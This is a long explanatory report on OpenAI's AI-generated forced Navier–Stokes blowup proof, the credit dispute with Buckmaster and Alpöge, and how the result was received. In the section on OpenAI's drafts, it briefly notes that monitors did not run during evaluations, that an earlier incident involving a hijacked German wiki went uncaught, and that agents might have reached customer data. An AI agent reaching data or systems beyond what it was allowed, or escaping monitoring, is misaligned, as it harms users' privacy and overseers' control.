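Lei and Ren, of Fudan University in Shanghai, have done the most to make the Navier–Stokes proof readable. Their two papers, from September and November, rebuild the vortex and then the waves in more than 280 pages. They call OpenAI's work "a major advance" and claim no original mathematics, but they simplified the proof. They found a linear model that explains how to build the inner core, and they recompute the pressure once per correction cycle, whereas OpenAI's proof recomputes it after every step. Their simplifications are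 evidence that people now understand the argument well enough to shorten parts of it, which a Lean check alone could not have shown.

Constantin and colleagues proved that the same kind of blowup cannot happen without the force. In the shrinking core near the axis, OpenAI's flow is exactly symmetric under rotation. If the force were analytic, the velocity would be analytic in space at each moment before the blowup, and an analytic flow that is symmetric in a small region is symmetric everywhere. The waves in the annulus are not symmetric, so they would have to disappear. The paper also proves that a fully symmetric flow with these rates of growth stays bounded, which rules out this kind of blowup for any analytic force, including a force of zero. The theorem also implies that the force can't be zero throughout any neighborhood of the singular point, although OpenAI's force fades faster than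 any power of the distance to that point.

In *Density of Forces Producing Navier–Stokes Blowup*, Cao, Chi and Nie (2026) make a small calm hole in any given smooth flow and put a shrunken copy of OpenAI's blowup inside it. A copy $\lambda$ times smaller needs a force $\lambda^3$ times as strong, but the force acts in a volume $\lambda^3$ times smaller and for a time $\lambda^2$ times shorter. Measured by a norm that counts $s$ derivatives in space and adds up over time, the extra force is proportional to $\lambda^{s-1/2}$. For $s < 1/2$ this goes to zero as the copy shrinks, so in this norm there are forces arbitrarily close to any smooth force that cause a blowup.

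This partly answers the complaint that OpenAI's force is an isolated case, but it does not show that blowup is typical. For comparison, there are fractions arbitrarily close to every number, but a number picked at random is almost never a fraction. The norm also involves so few derivatives that even a violent push counts as small if it is brief and confined to a tiny region.

### Whether the force makes the problem too easy

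Scientific American reported that most experts write the problem without the force, assuming it doesn't affect whether a blowup occurs. Silvestre's objection, described above, is that the unforced question is the important one. The objection has a good mathematical basis, because the leftover only has to be smooth in the forced problem but has to be exactly zero in the unforced one. OpenAI's correction cycle makes the leftover as small as one likes near the singularity, and the force accounts for what remains. The Euler proof had to make the leftover exactly zero. Constantin and colleagues' theorem shows that nobody can do this for the vortex in the Navier–Stokes proof without changing its design.

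But adding a force does not make blowup easy if the force has to be smooth. Mathematicians already had examples of blowup with forces that are not smooth. *Blow-up and uniqueness of Leray-Hopf solutions to forced Navier-Stokes equations* (Galdi and Gazzola, June 2026) gives forces that make a three-dimensional fluid blow up infinitely many times within a finite period. Nobody regarded this as a solution of the prize problem.

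In two dimensions, no smooth force, however chosen, produces a blowup. Rougher forces can, and *Finite-time blow-up for the forced 2D Navier-Stokes equations* (2026) gives examples in which the force is less well behaved in time and the enstrophy (the total squared rotation rate of the fluid) becomes infinite. So a smooth force can't produce a singularity unless the equations themselves allow one. OpenAI's theorem shows that the three-dimensional equations do allow one, and that friction does not always prevent it. The theorem leaves open whether a singularity can form without an external force.

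On November 20, Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a 79-page paper, written with the help of AI, which argues that the three-dimensional equations can also blow up with no force. According to *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof* (Faisal, 2026), the argument depends on a numerical calculation that they had not released by November 21. This makes it seem closer to Hou's work than to the cascades. Until the calculation is released, other mathematicians can't check the decisive step, and the unforced problem is not settled. A complete proof would refute at least one of the smoothness statements, A and B.

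### The prize

OpenAI's proof still resolves the official problem, but awarding the prize takes longer. Under the Clay Mathematics Institute's 2018 *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems*, the institute considers a solution only after a qualifying outlet has published it, at least two years have passed since then, and mathematicians around the world have generally accepted it. The institute takes no direct submissions, so it could still consider the proof even though OpenAI has decided not to claim the money.

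OpenAI published the proof on its own website. Even if the institute counted that website as a qualifying outlet, it could not consider the case before September 2028. If the two years start only when a journal publishes the proof, the wait will be longer.

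## The dispute with Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge

According to OpenAI, the rumor that set its researchers to work on September 1 turned out to be about Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge. The two had solved several problems close to a Millennium problem, but not the Millennium problem itself.

Buckmaster is a professor at New York University who specializes in fluids. He and Vlad Vicol had earlier shown that finite-energy weak solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations are not always unique, a result that OpenAI's paper cites. Alpöge is a mathematician at Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor. In July 2026 he announced that one of Anthropic's models had settled the Jacobian conjecture, an algebra problem from 1939. *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026) describes how the news reached London mathematicians overnight and dominated their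 conversation at lunch the next day. After that, people who heard a rumor linking Alpöge to a big problem were likely to assume that Anthropic was involved.

Buckmaster says the collaboration was purely personal and involved no agreement with either employer. He paid for his group's AI tools from his research funds, and much of that money went to OpenAI.

### What the two had proved

They wanted to produce blowups with smooth forces, starting from the work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, whose blowups used forces that were not quite smooth. They succeeded for three systems of equations.

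The simplest describes fluid seeping through a porous material such as sand. In two dimensions, with density $\rho$ and height as the second coordinate, the equations are

$$u = -\nabla p - (0,\rho), \qquad \frac{\partial \rho}{\partial t} + u\cdot\nabla\rho = f, \qquad \operatorname{div} u = 0.$$

Here the fluid has no momentum. The density at each moment determines the velocity, which then moves the density. The Boussinesq equations describe a fluid that does have momentum, and in which warm parts rise and cool parts sink. Without friction, the two-dimensional version behaves much like a three-dimensional Euler flow that is symmetric about an axis, with buoyancy pushing warm fluid upward much as centrifugal force pushes spinning fluid outward. This makes Boussinesq a natural last step before the third system, the Euler equations in three dimensions.

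For most of a year the work went slowly and yielded only the porous-material result. On August 15 Buckmaster and Alpöge obtained results for the Boussinesq and Euler equations, and on August 22 they had a Lean check. They used Anthropic's model Claude and Codex, mostly running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer GPT-6 Astra helped only with writing up and auditing the arguments. Quanta Magazine reported that Buckmaster called the first AI-generated proof Alpöge sent him "the most horrendous I have ever read". The two spent the following weeks trying to make it understandable to people.

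They also believed they had a blowup for a version of Navier–Stokes with weakened friction, but its Lean check was unfinished. This version replaces the friction term $\nu\,\Delta u$ with $-\nu(-\Delta)^{\alpha}u$, where $\alpha$ is below 1. Ordinary friction damps a wave 100 times as fast if the wave is ten times shorter. With $\alpha = 1/2$, the weakened friction damps the shorter wave only ten times as fast, so fine structures survive more easily. The prize problem requires $\alpha = 1$, and the pair did not claim a proof for that case.

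Buckmaster and Alpöge's Euler theorem includes a force, so it is weaker than OpenAI's, which has none. But they had their theorem at least 19 days earlier, and OpenAI recognizes their priority on forced Euler. Tao (2026) called their work "a remarkable achievement" about half an hour after they posted it. He added that they had to release it far earlier than planned.

### September 1 to 8

Buckmaster gave his account in a four-page statement that he posted with the papers. OpenAI's account comes from the announcement and from X posts by Bubeck, who leads the company's mathematics team, and Sam Altman, its chief executive. TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* summarizes those posts. In the table, a dash means the side gave no event for that day.

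| Date | Buckmaster's account | OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, September 1 | — | Researchers hear that someone has solved two Millennium problems and start work on all the open ones |
| Wednesday, September 2 | A colleague emails him a rumor that Anthropic has solved a major problem | Alpöge contacts an OpenAI employee unprompted (Bubeck) |
| Thursday, September 3 | He writes to a mathematician at OpenAI, who replies the same day, asks for details and offers computing power. He asks to talk the following week | — |
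| Friday, September 4 | OpenAI asks to meet that day. He again says the following week | — |
| Saturday, September 5 | — | The agents find the Navier–Stokes proof |
| Sunday, September 6 | OpenAI asks at 12:45 to meet at any point that day. He speaks twice with Bubeck and the other mathematician and declines two offers | The Lean check finishes. Bubeck texts Alpöge to propose a coordinated release, then talks with Buckmaster |
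| Monday, September 7 | He leaves a request for another call unanswered and posts the papers and statement at 11:58 p.m. New York time | — |
| Tuesday, September 8 | He asks publicly whether OpenAI used a customer's data to beat the customer | OpenAI publishes its proof and denies having seen the pair's work. Bubeck and Altman reply on X |

Both sides say that OpenAI began its work after hearing a rumor, that it offered Buckmaster authorship but did not make Alpöge the same offer, and that someone on the call brought up Buckmaster's career. They disagree about what OpenAI knew and what the participants meant.

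### When OpenAI knew whose work it was

OpenAI says its researchers "later realized" that the rumor was related to Buckmaster and Alpöge, but gives no date. It says it contacted the two after finishing the Lean check on September 6. Someone who read only the announcement would conclude that OpenAI and the pair had no contact while the agents were working.

Buckmaster's email shows that at least one mathematician at OpenAI knew whose work it was by Thursday, September 3, two days before the agents found the proof. Buckmaster said that day that the rumor was probably about him, and he named Alpöge. He explained that the project was personal and that the two would soon post work they were confident in. Alpöge may have contacted OpenAI even earlier, since Bubeck himself says Alpöge approached an employee there on Wednesday, but nobody has published what Alpöge said.

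The accounts can both be accurate if the mathematician who received the email didn't pass it on and the announcement describes only Bubeck's approach. But the reply makes the first condition doubtful. Buckmaster quotes the mathematician as writing that details would be useful "to avoid competing here", which would be odd without some idea that OpenAI might be working on the same problem. By then, OpenAI's agents had been working on every open Millennium problem for two days. The part of the correspondence that Buckmaster published doesn't mention that effort.

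The email didn't describe any mathematics or mention fluids or forces, and it warned that people were confused about which problem the rumor concerned. The names were still a clue, because anyone who looked up Buckmaster would find a specialist in fluids, and Navier–Stokes is the only Millennium problem about fluids.

OpenAI says it shifted its agents to Navier–Stokes because they had solved Euler. By the timings it gave, the Euler solution can't have arrived before late Thursday afternoon, the day of Buckmaster's email. Either the solution or the email would have been a good reason to concentrate on Navier–Stokes. The public dates don't show which one prompted the shift, or whether the people running the agents had heard about the email.

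### The offers

In his first message to Alpöge, Bubeck said that an internal model had proved Navier–Stokes "with very little human input" and promised to share everything, including the prompts people had written. He added, "All the academic accolades for this historic result goes to you and Tristan." Alpöge asked which theorem OpenAI had, and Bubeck answered that it was a forced blowup, both in unbounded space and in the periodic box.

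Bubeck says he learned only on the call with Buckmaster that the pair had solved Euler, not Navier–Stokes. That removed the reason for a joint announcement of the same theorem, and the discussion moved to other arrangements.

Buckmaster reports two proposals. In one, the pair would post their Euler result and OpenAI would post its Navier–Stokes result the next day. In the other, the pair would post their Euler result, and then Buckmaster alone would write a paper presenting the Navier–Stokes result, acknowledging that OpenAI's model had solved it. Altman describes the proposals similarly, except that Buckmaster would have been the lead author of a rewrite. Bubeck says he wanted to give the pair access to the internal model so they could try to get from Euler to Navier–Stokes themselves, but did not know how to do so when one of them worked for Anthropic. Buckmaster's statement doesn't mention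 this idea.

OpenAI also offered to say publicly that the pair deserved the Clay prize. In an X post reproduced in eChai Ventures' *The Navier-Stokes Week*, Alpöge later described this as an offer of a Millennium Prize if he came off the paper. The Clay Mathematics Institute decides who gets the prize, but a public recommendation from the company that held the proof would have had some influence.

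According to Buckmaster, Bubeck "twice asserted that he wanted Levent removed from authorship" and found it annoying that Alpöge worked at Anthropic. Bubeck replied that he "never ever" asked to take Alpöge's name off Alpöge's own work. His remark that "it would be simpler if Levent was not an Anthropic employee" was about the rewrite of OpenAI's proof.

In his statement, Buckmaster puts the remark right after the proposal for a Navier–Stokes paper, where Bubeck puts it too. If the remark is about that paper, the two men agree that OpenAI was willing to have Buckmaster as an author but not Alpöge, because of Alpöge's employer. Many readers took the accusation to be about the Euler papers, which Alpöge had co-written. That would have been a far more serious accusation, but Buckmaster doesn't make it in his statement.

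Bubeck's reason is that an Anthropic employee should not be an author of OpenAI's work. This is an understandable business concern, but it is hard to reconcile with the usual academic rule that authorship follows contribution. By OpenAI's account, neither man had contributed to its proof. If rewriting the argument qualified Buckmaster for authorship, it should have qualified Alpöge too.

Bubeck also doubted that Alpöge was acting privately. He says the pair admitted to using internal Anthropic models on the Euler proof, and that Alpöge's posts on X had made the project look at least partly like Anthropic's. Alpöge did not join the calls despite repeated requests, which left Bubeck feeling that he was negotiating with Anthropic through Buckmaster. Buckmaster's statement lists Claude among the tools but does not specify the version. If the two did use an unreleased model, they had help that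 few academics could get, and "purely personal" is a less accurate description of the arrangement, though this would not change who deserved credit for the Euler theorem.

### The career remark

Buckmaster told OpenAI that he would go public if it released the result as it had proposed. He says the reply was "Why would you ruin your career?", a remark that Axios and other outlets attributed to Bubeck. When Buckmaster asked what his career had to do with it, he says, he was told that if he didn't want the speaker to be nice, "then I don't have to be nice."

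Bubeck does not deny the first remark. He says the call had turned hostile. After listening to "a litany of slander" and a threat to take unfounded accusations to the press, he says, he asked why anyone would risk a career over them. He apologized for an "extremely poor choice of words" and says he took them back immediately.

In Bubeck's account, the remark was a clumsy warning that false accusations would damage whoever made them. It sounds more like a threat if the second sentence followed, and the apology, as TNW reported it, covers only the first. TNW writes that Buckmaster described the career remark as a threat, but his statement repeats the words without characterizing them. Nobody has published a recording.

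Later that Sunday, according to Buckmaster, Alpöge received a text proposing that he and Bubeck talk one on one, because Buckmaster might not be "fully rational right now". Alpöge declined and said the conversations should be with Buckmaster.

### Whether OpenAI saw the drafts

Buckmaster and Alpöge had put their drafts into Codex throughout the project, so the drafts passed through OpenAI's computers. When Buckmaster heard on the call that OpenAI's proof used a force, he took it as "a bright red flag", because he knew of almost nobody else trying that approach.

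OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work by any means before the pair released it. Bubeck told reporters, "We did not use their prompt or proofs to prompt our models," according to Scientific American. Noam Brown, an OpenAI research scientist, wrote that nobody had looked at the pair's prompts and that the model ran on high-security computers without live web access.

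Outsiders can't check any of this, but Bubeck's first text is evidence in OpenAI's favor. He offered the pair the credit for Navier–Stokes, which he would have had little reason to do if he had read their drafts and seen that they had only got as far as Euler. He seems to have believed the rumor. The text is evidence about Bubeck and probably about the colleagues who agreed to it, but not about everyone at the company.

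The denial is harder to assess for the agents than for the people. Brown acknowledged that OpenAI's monitors used to run only on products in use, not during evaluations, and TNW reports that no monitoring system caught an earlier incident involving a hijacked German wiki. OpenAI says it monitored and isolated the agents in the Navier–Stokes run. Nobody has produced evidence that the agents reached customer data.

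### Whether the drafts entered the training data

A model can also learn from a document in its training data without anyone looking the document up. On the call, Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on the Codex sessions, and he says he got no answer.

The announcement left open the possibility, which OpenAI called unlikely, that "de-identified data derived from their usage of our products" had improved its models. De-identified data is data from which a company has removed names and other details that point to a person. This protects privacy but does little to protect a mathematician's unpublished idea, which remains in the data. The wording is also broad enough that it could mean the text of a draft or just a user's rating of an answer.

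Whether OpenAI was allowed to train on the sessions depends on what kind of accounts the pair used. By default, OpenAI does not train on what business customers enter, but it may use conversations from personal accounts unless the user opts out. *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the rule for personal accounts also covers Codex. Buckmaster says he paid a large bill, but that doesn't show which kind of account he had.

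The timing means that the pair's sessions could have been in the training data. They had their Euler proof on August 15, and OpenAI began training the new model on August 28. By then there were 13 days of sessions about the finished proof and most of a year of earlier ones. After reading the announcement, Buckmaster wrote on Mastodon that OpenAI was "openly admitting" to using training data from after the pair's discovery. His claim goes further than the announcement, which gave the date when training began but did not say when the data came from.

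The published proofs make wholesale copying unlikely. A model that had learned the pair's argument might have produced a forced Euler blowup, but OpenAI's agents produced an unforced one, which is harder. The two Euler proofs share the idea of ever finer layers, but Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had already published that idea, and the agents could read their papers. OpenAI relies on the same comparison when it says the proofs "differ significantly", and Altman wrote, once he could see the pair's work, that the approaches appeared to be different.

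After a first reading on the evening of the announcement, Alpöge wrote that OpenAI's proof looked closer to another Euler blowup proof he and Buckmaster had than to the one they had just posted. He called this an impression "so far", made no accusation, and credited OpenAI for admitting what it could not exclude. If drafts of that other proof also went through Codex, comparing OpenAI's paper with the published ones does not cover everything the model could have learned from.

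OpenAI could answer part of the question by checking its records to see whether the accounts allowed training and whether the sessions went into any training set. If the sessions did, measuring their effect would be much harder. A clean test would require retraining the model without them and repeating the whole effort, and even then a single success or failure might be luck.

Buckmaster wrote in his statement that he had not seen OpenAI's proof and did not know how its model worked or whether it had used his data. He added, "I am not accusing anyone of anything." Widely shared summaries on X left out these caveats. One with 263,000 views ended with his unanswered question about training, leaving readers to draw the conclusion themselves. He came much closer to an accusation later on Mastodon, when he asked whether it is ethical to use a customer's data to try to scoop the customer.

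Even without proof that this happened here, a mathematician who uses a company's model on unpublished work now has to consider that the company may work on the same problem with far greater resources. According to Live Science, OpenAI's representatives said that a customer would have paid $15 million for an effort like the one on Navier–Stokes. Few research grants in pure mathematics come near that sum.

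### What the rumor could have told OpenAI

OpenAI does not dispute that the rumor started the effort. Altman wrote that the company tried the problems because of rumors "on the internet last week" that Anthropic's models had solved one, and because "we were curious if ours could do it too". The internal model's recent progress was also a motive.

The source of the rumor is less clear than Altman's phrase suggests. Most people saw it in a post by Andrew Curran, who writes about AI, predicting that Anthropic would announce a Navier–Stokes proof by Claude. The post drew 3.4 million views over a weekend, but it can't have prompted OpenAI's effort. Elliot Glazer, who runs mathematics at the research group Epoch AI, traced the rumor in a joking post on X that eChai Ventures reproduces. He places Curran's prediction after September 3. Glazer had first heard the story days earlier, at third hand,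 from an OpenAI employee. None of the people spreading it at OpenAI could name a source outside the company. Buckmaster says Alpöge had received tips that someone had passed information about their progress to OpenAI.

If someone did, it matters how much they passed on. Glazer later heard that the original rumor was that Claude had proved both Navier–Stokes and the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem, "true". For Navier–Stokes that would mean smoothness, the opposite of what the pair were working toward, so a researcher who acted on the rumor would have put the agents on statements A and B. Such a rumor could still help, because it is easier to spend millions of dollars on a problem if you believe a rival has just solved it.

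Buckmaster suspects that OpenAI learned more than that. He argues that nobody could get a model to come up with a smooth force within days just by giving it the problem statement. But statements C and D explicitly allow a force, which an agent assigned to prove either one would notice at once. The agent could also have found Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers, which had already used a force. So the force is weak evidence of a leak, although Buckmaster had good reason to be alarmed when he first heard about it.

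He also reports hearing on the call that the work had begun with the unforced problem. That is consistent with OpenAI's account of groups working on every version if the early effort went mainly into the unforced Euler problem. But if the researchers started on the forced versions only after September 3, his suspicion would be much better supported. The dated prompts would show when that work began, and OpenAI says it offered to let the pair see all of them.

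### Since September 8

Alpöge's post on the day of the announcement was the friendliest part of the exchange. He wrote that he would have been glad to collaborate with OpenAI and did not care about authorship of the Navier–Stokes step, but that the offer to drop him from the paper had settled the matter. He described the project as mostly him and Claude having fun, not an institutional effort, and thought it a shame that the laboratories had not cooperated.

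The dispute over credit soon extended to the people whose ideas both teams had used. In *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026), an anonymous Belgian researcher contrasted Buckmaster's praise for Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa with the title page of OpenAI's paper, which lists only "OPENAI" as the author. That makes it impossible to tell what came from the company's researchers and what came from the agents. OpenAI's announcement mentions neither Córdoba nor Martínez-Zoroa, though according to Popular AI, by September 13 the paper itself placed its construction in a line of work that included theirs.

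Two weeks after the announcement, Brumfiel (2026) was still reporting a clash between the pair and OpenAI in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*. On September 30, Elwes (2026) recommended a new interview with Buckmaster on Numberphile, a YouTube channel about mathematics. Buckmaster and Alpöge have kept working together, and announced their unforced Navier–Stokes result on November 20. The same day, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean.

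No independent inquiry has published findings on the September calls or on the Codex data. TNW listed the facts that would settle the data question: which OpenAI products and plans the pair used, whether the company could train on data from them, and what the agents' logs contain. Buckmaster and Alpöge could say which plans they had, and OpenAI has the logs.

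## How the result was announced and received, September 7 to 10

Mathematicians first read about OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof in a statement by Tristan Buckmaster, who was in a dispute with OpenAI and had not seen the proof. He posted the statement, three papers and their Lean files at 11:58 p.m. New York time on Monday, September 7. His statement was the only public account of the result for about half a day.

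The first reactions that night were to the mathematics. In the blog post *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term*, Terence Tao called Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge's work exciting. He added that mathematicians now widely expected that a smooth force could produce a singularity in the Navier–Stokes equations too. *Finite-time blowup*, a post on the blog Quomodocumque, relayed Tao's view that the pair's method might not be far from doing this. Diego Córdoba told Scientific American the next day that he and Luis Martínez-Zoroa were "a little bit in shock."

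A little before 6 a.m. on Tuesday, Buckmaster wrote on Mastodon that what the newest models could do was "a far bigger story" than the one in his statement. He hoped the laboratories would "set the petty posturing aside." Scientific American based its first report largely on his statement and published it before OpenAI had answered a request for comment.

OpenAI gave its own account on Tuesday, in a call with reporters, a post on its website and a thread on X. On the call, Mark Chen, the chief research officer, denied that any person or AI system had searched user data to solve the problem and said he was disappointed by the allegations. The Next Web reported on the call in *The mathematicians published machine-checkable proofs*. As far as its writer knew, OpenAI had not yet published its proof, and the article contrasted the call with the pair's release, which anyone could check by machine.

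That contrast lasted a few hours at most. Buckmaster's post in *The Navier-Stokes Week AI* (2026) quotes OpenAI's website 24 minutes before the X thread began at 1:20 p.m. in New York. The website post was therefore up by 12:56 p.m., within 13 hours of Buckmaster's release. OpenAI released the paper and the Lean files with its post.

The X thread reached far more people than the paper could. In an archived copy of the thread, OpenAI's post about the 88 hours and 10,000 agents has 3.1 million views, and the post that describes the vortex and links to the paper has 1.7 million.

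### What OpenAI said the result was for

OpenAI said it published the proof to "report on the substantial progress of our AI models" and to tell the world what to expect from the next ones. The announcement presents the result mainly as a measure of the model's ability. It explains the problem and its history clearly, but it doesn't discuss what the answer means for the study of fluids or which questions mathematicians might now take up.

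Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI and the company's announcement both presented the result as a measure of AI's progress, but they described it somewhat differently. Bubeck, in the report carried by The Straits Times, called the solution "a spectacular culmination of the arc we have seen over the past twelve months." The announcement describes it as "not a culmination, but rather a snapshot in time."

There is a decent case for publishing a result this way, because other people need to know if a company has a model that can solve such a problem in days. OpenAI also wrote that its goals might require "more deliberate choices about the pace of progress." But the publicity was useful to the company too. The Next Web pointed out that OpenAI was preparing to go public while investors were arguing about what AI companies are worth.

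OpenAI gave no reason for declining the million-dollar prize. In a second article, The Next Web called the decision the clearest available sign that OpenAI doubted whether the proof met the prize's criteria. This reading is wrong, because OpenAI stated outright that it had established statements C and D, both of which allow a force. The article also mixes up the two Euler results, attributing the unforced one to Buckmaster and Alpöge. OpenAI more likely declined because the money was small compared with the cost of the computing, and collecting it would have worsened the quarrel over credit.

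The Next Web also read OpenAI's recognition of the pair's priority on forced Euler as a concession, arguing that a company facing baseless allegations doesn't usually respond by offering priority. But by OpenAI's account, it made that offer on September 6, the day before Buckmaster went public. The announcement congratulated the pair on a "remarkable mathematical achievement" but offered no similar praise to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

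### What mathematicians could read

The first 23 of the 165 pages of *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* contain an introduction, a physical description of the flow with diagrams, and an outline of the proof. A specialist can learn from them how the blowup works and why some of its odder features are there. The common complaint that AI systems produce proofs without explanations is therefore only partly true of this paper.

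For example, the vortex is not quite symmetric between top and bottom. According to the paper, perfect symmetry would make the flow along the axis vanish at the middle plane, along with the differences in speed that amplify the waves there. A slight upward bias in the flow restores enough amplification. But readers can't learn from the paper whether the agents tried a symmetric vortex first, how they noticed the problem, or how many other designs they abandoned. Mathematicians often want that information more than the final estimates, because it helps them with the next problem.

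The paper was weaker in crediting earlier work. The copy posted on September 8 has no acknowledgments section. Its references include a 2016 paper in which Tao constructed a blowup for a modified version of the Navier–Stokes equations, but nothing by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. OpenAI describes several of their results in its companion paper on Euler. The Navier–Stokes proof works differently from theirs, but they had made blowup with a force a serious line of research, and a reader would expect the introduction to a paper on forced blowup to mention them.

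OpenAI corrected its reference list within two days. On September 10, the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) was already citing references 6 to 8 of OpenAI's paper for the work of Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng. By then many people had read or heard about the first version.

The announcement also omits failed attempts. OpenAI disclosed how many messages and tokens its agents used, but not what happened to the groups that tried to prove smoothness, or how far any group got on the other five open Millennium problems. If thousands of agents attacked one of those problems and all got stuck at the same step, anyone deciding whether to spend years on it would benefit from knowing that. A company has obvious reasons to withhold such results, since they would show competitors what its best model cannot do.

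The European Mathematical Society worried more about access. Although anyone can check the proof, only OpenAI can use the model that found it. The society called this restriction "a major problem" for open science and equal opportunity.

### The coverage

Most outlets led with the solution, including Quanta Magazine, Semafor, the New York Times report in The Straits Times, and Nature's *OpenAI claims huge maths breakthrough on a famed ‘Millennium Problem’* (2026). Freiberger (2026) was more careful, presenting the news as a question in *Has AI cracked a $1m maths problem?* Axios led with the credit dispute, and Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* took its headline from Buckmaster's account of the September 6 call. Scientific American's second report and Smithsonian Magazine covered the proof and the controversy together. Willison (2026) thought the "accusations of skulduggery"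 had somewhat overshadowed the discovery.

Axios focused on whether scientists can safely use AI companies' tools for unpublished discoveries, a question that would have been just as pressing if the theorem had been minor. It quoted no outside expert on the mathematics.

When reporters asked about the theorem itself, mathematicians often said they were pleased. Charles Fefferman told Quanta Magazine that he was "thrilled" the problem was solved. Martínez-Zoroa said it would have been nice if he and Córdoba had done it themselves, but that he was very happy for Buckmaster. He said he had nothing against AI, but that until recently it hadn't suited the way he worked, and added, "I'll have to adapt, clearly."

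Tao was more worried. In the Times report he called the Millennium problems "lighthouses", which draw the efforts of many scientists to one place. He compared solving a problem to lifting weights at a gym, where having a machine do the lifting defeats the purpose. The comparison explains why a correct answer can disappoint a mathematician, but unlike a workout, a proof is useful to other people, who can study it and build on it however it was found.

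Some of the reporting exaggerated what the theorem means. The Times suggested that, in theory, the laws of physics would break down and water could spontaneously explode, though it added that scientists don't expect this to happen. Scientific American called the equations "fatally flawed." Quanta Magazine correctly explained that the theorem concerns an idealized fluid and gives engineers no reason to stop using the equations.

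Both sides took firmer positions as the coverage continued. Buckmaster's statement had said that he was accusing nobody. In 华尔街见闻's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联名愤怒，OpenAI退出赞助*, a Chinese report from the end of the week, he says that there is no evidence OpenAI trained on his data, but that the proof's methods and the timing strongly suggest it. He adds that fighting a trillion-dollar company is frightening and that "we" are all afraid of OpenAI. On Tuesday the company could not rule out an indirect influence, but it now insisted that his Codex prompts could not have affected the system in any way. The report gives no evidence for either side's stronger claim.

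### Tao on scarce problems and rumors

On Tuesday afternoon, about three hours after OpenAI's thread on X, Tao (2026) posted a thread on Mastodon. It continued his argument from September 3 that AI is using up mathematics' supply of good open problems.

Tao says good problems can run short even though anyone can make up as many problems as they like, just as a country surrounded by an ocean can run short of drinking water. Nobody knows the $10^{10^{10}}$th digit of pi, for example, but finding it would probably teach us nothing. A good problem is likely to reveal new ideas or connections, and is neither too easy nor hopelessly hard for existing methods.

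Mathematicians find such problems partly by noticing where the difficulty lies. Tao argued that AI has evened out the difficulty of problems in many areas, without leaving a clear border between what it can and can't do. The technology changes too fast for anyone to draw that border, and the companies make it harder by keeping their failures and methods secret. So the scarce resource is now a promising problem that someone has identified. Tao warned that even a rumor that a person is working on one can set off a huge AI effort, which solves the problem before the original project has reached its potential. Mathematicians would then have a reason to stop sharing their ideas.

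The remark about rumors matches what OpenAI had announced that day about its own effort. The rest of the argument applies less well to Navier–Stokes. The problem had been on a public list for 26 years, so nobody leaked the problem itself. The rumor was that someone had just solved it, and it spread even though Buckmaster and Alpöge had kept their progress fairly quiet.

Secrecy would have hurt the pair too, because they built on partial results that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had published along the way. If those two had kept their method private until they had a smooth force, the pair would have had nothing to extend. That is a strong reason to share Tao's fear. A few days later, Сизов (2026), in *Ворожнеча OpenAI з математиками загострюється*, reported a related worry among mathematicians, who were asking whether their own work in Codex had gone into OpenAI's new models.

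Baker doesn't accept that good problems are running out. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, he mentions dozens of problems in his notebooks that public AI models can't solve, and he expects to come up with harder ones easily if AI solves those. But Tao did not say that mathematicians would run out of hard problems. The two disagree only if Baker's harder problems would be as fruitful as the old ones, and nobody can know that before people have worked on them.

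Tao returned to the subject in a comment on his blog on Wednesday, September 9. According to Howlett, he had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI a few months earlier, after years of public optimism about AI in mathematics. In the comment, he called the video "that infamous advertisement" and expressed mixed feelings about it. He thought the situation had become markedly worse because the companies were racing to build powerful autonomous systems "regardless of their actual value to society."

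He left this comment under Monday night's post, in which he praised theorems that Buckmaster and Alpöge found with the help of AI. His complaint was about the race to build systems that work without mathematicians, not about the use of AI in proofs.

### The Caltech Mathathon

The quarrel soon reached the Mathathon, a two-day competition organized by students at the California Institute of Technology. There, 100 teams were to explore how AI tools could responsibly "augment human understanding of mathematics." LAist's *Caltech students organized a ‘Mathathon’ sponsored by Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were set to sponsor it.

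According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI退出数学活动赞助，此前被批抢功制造“垃圾数学”* (2026), which retells a Business Insider article, the companies had promised $2 million in AI credits, or $20,000 per team. In the first round, each team would have 40 hours to work on an unsolved problem. At GPT-6 Astra's public price, $20,000 buys 400 million output tokens, about one three-hundredth of what OpenAI's agents used on Navier–Stokes but still far more than most professional mathematicians can afford.

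On Wednesday, the day after OpenAI's announcement, current and former Caltech mathematicians published an open letter against the Mathathon. They accused AI companies of "a campaign of scientific misinformation about the goals of mathematical research" (McKay, 2026, *OpenAI Is Beefing With Mathematicians, Will No Longer Sponsor Caltech ‘Mathathon’*). They also objected to "slop mathematics", by which they meant that companies announce solutions and leave researchers to verify, explain and sometimes refute them, without pay or credit. They feared that the Mathathon would let the companies take talented undergraduates' work for their advertising.

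The complaint about verification doesn't apply well to the Navier–Stokes proof, which came with a Lean check. The complaint about explanation applies better, since mathematicians outside the company later spent weeks and hundreds of pages making the argument easier to follow. Such work also came from outside companies that week. Buckmaster wrote that one of the three papers he had just released "can only be described as AI slop" and apologized for it. He blamed the rush to publish, which he attributed to outside pressure.

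OpenAI withdrew its sponsorship on Thursday, September 10, in a post on X by Dan Roberts, who two days earlier had described the researchers' part in the proof. He acknowledged that AI's rapid progress in mathematics was disruptive and said OpenAI wanted to talk more with mathematicians about how to integrate the technology and communicate its effects. It was unclear that day how much of the $2 million had been OpenAI's share.

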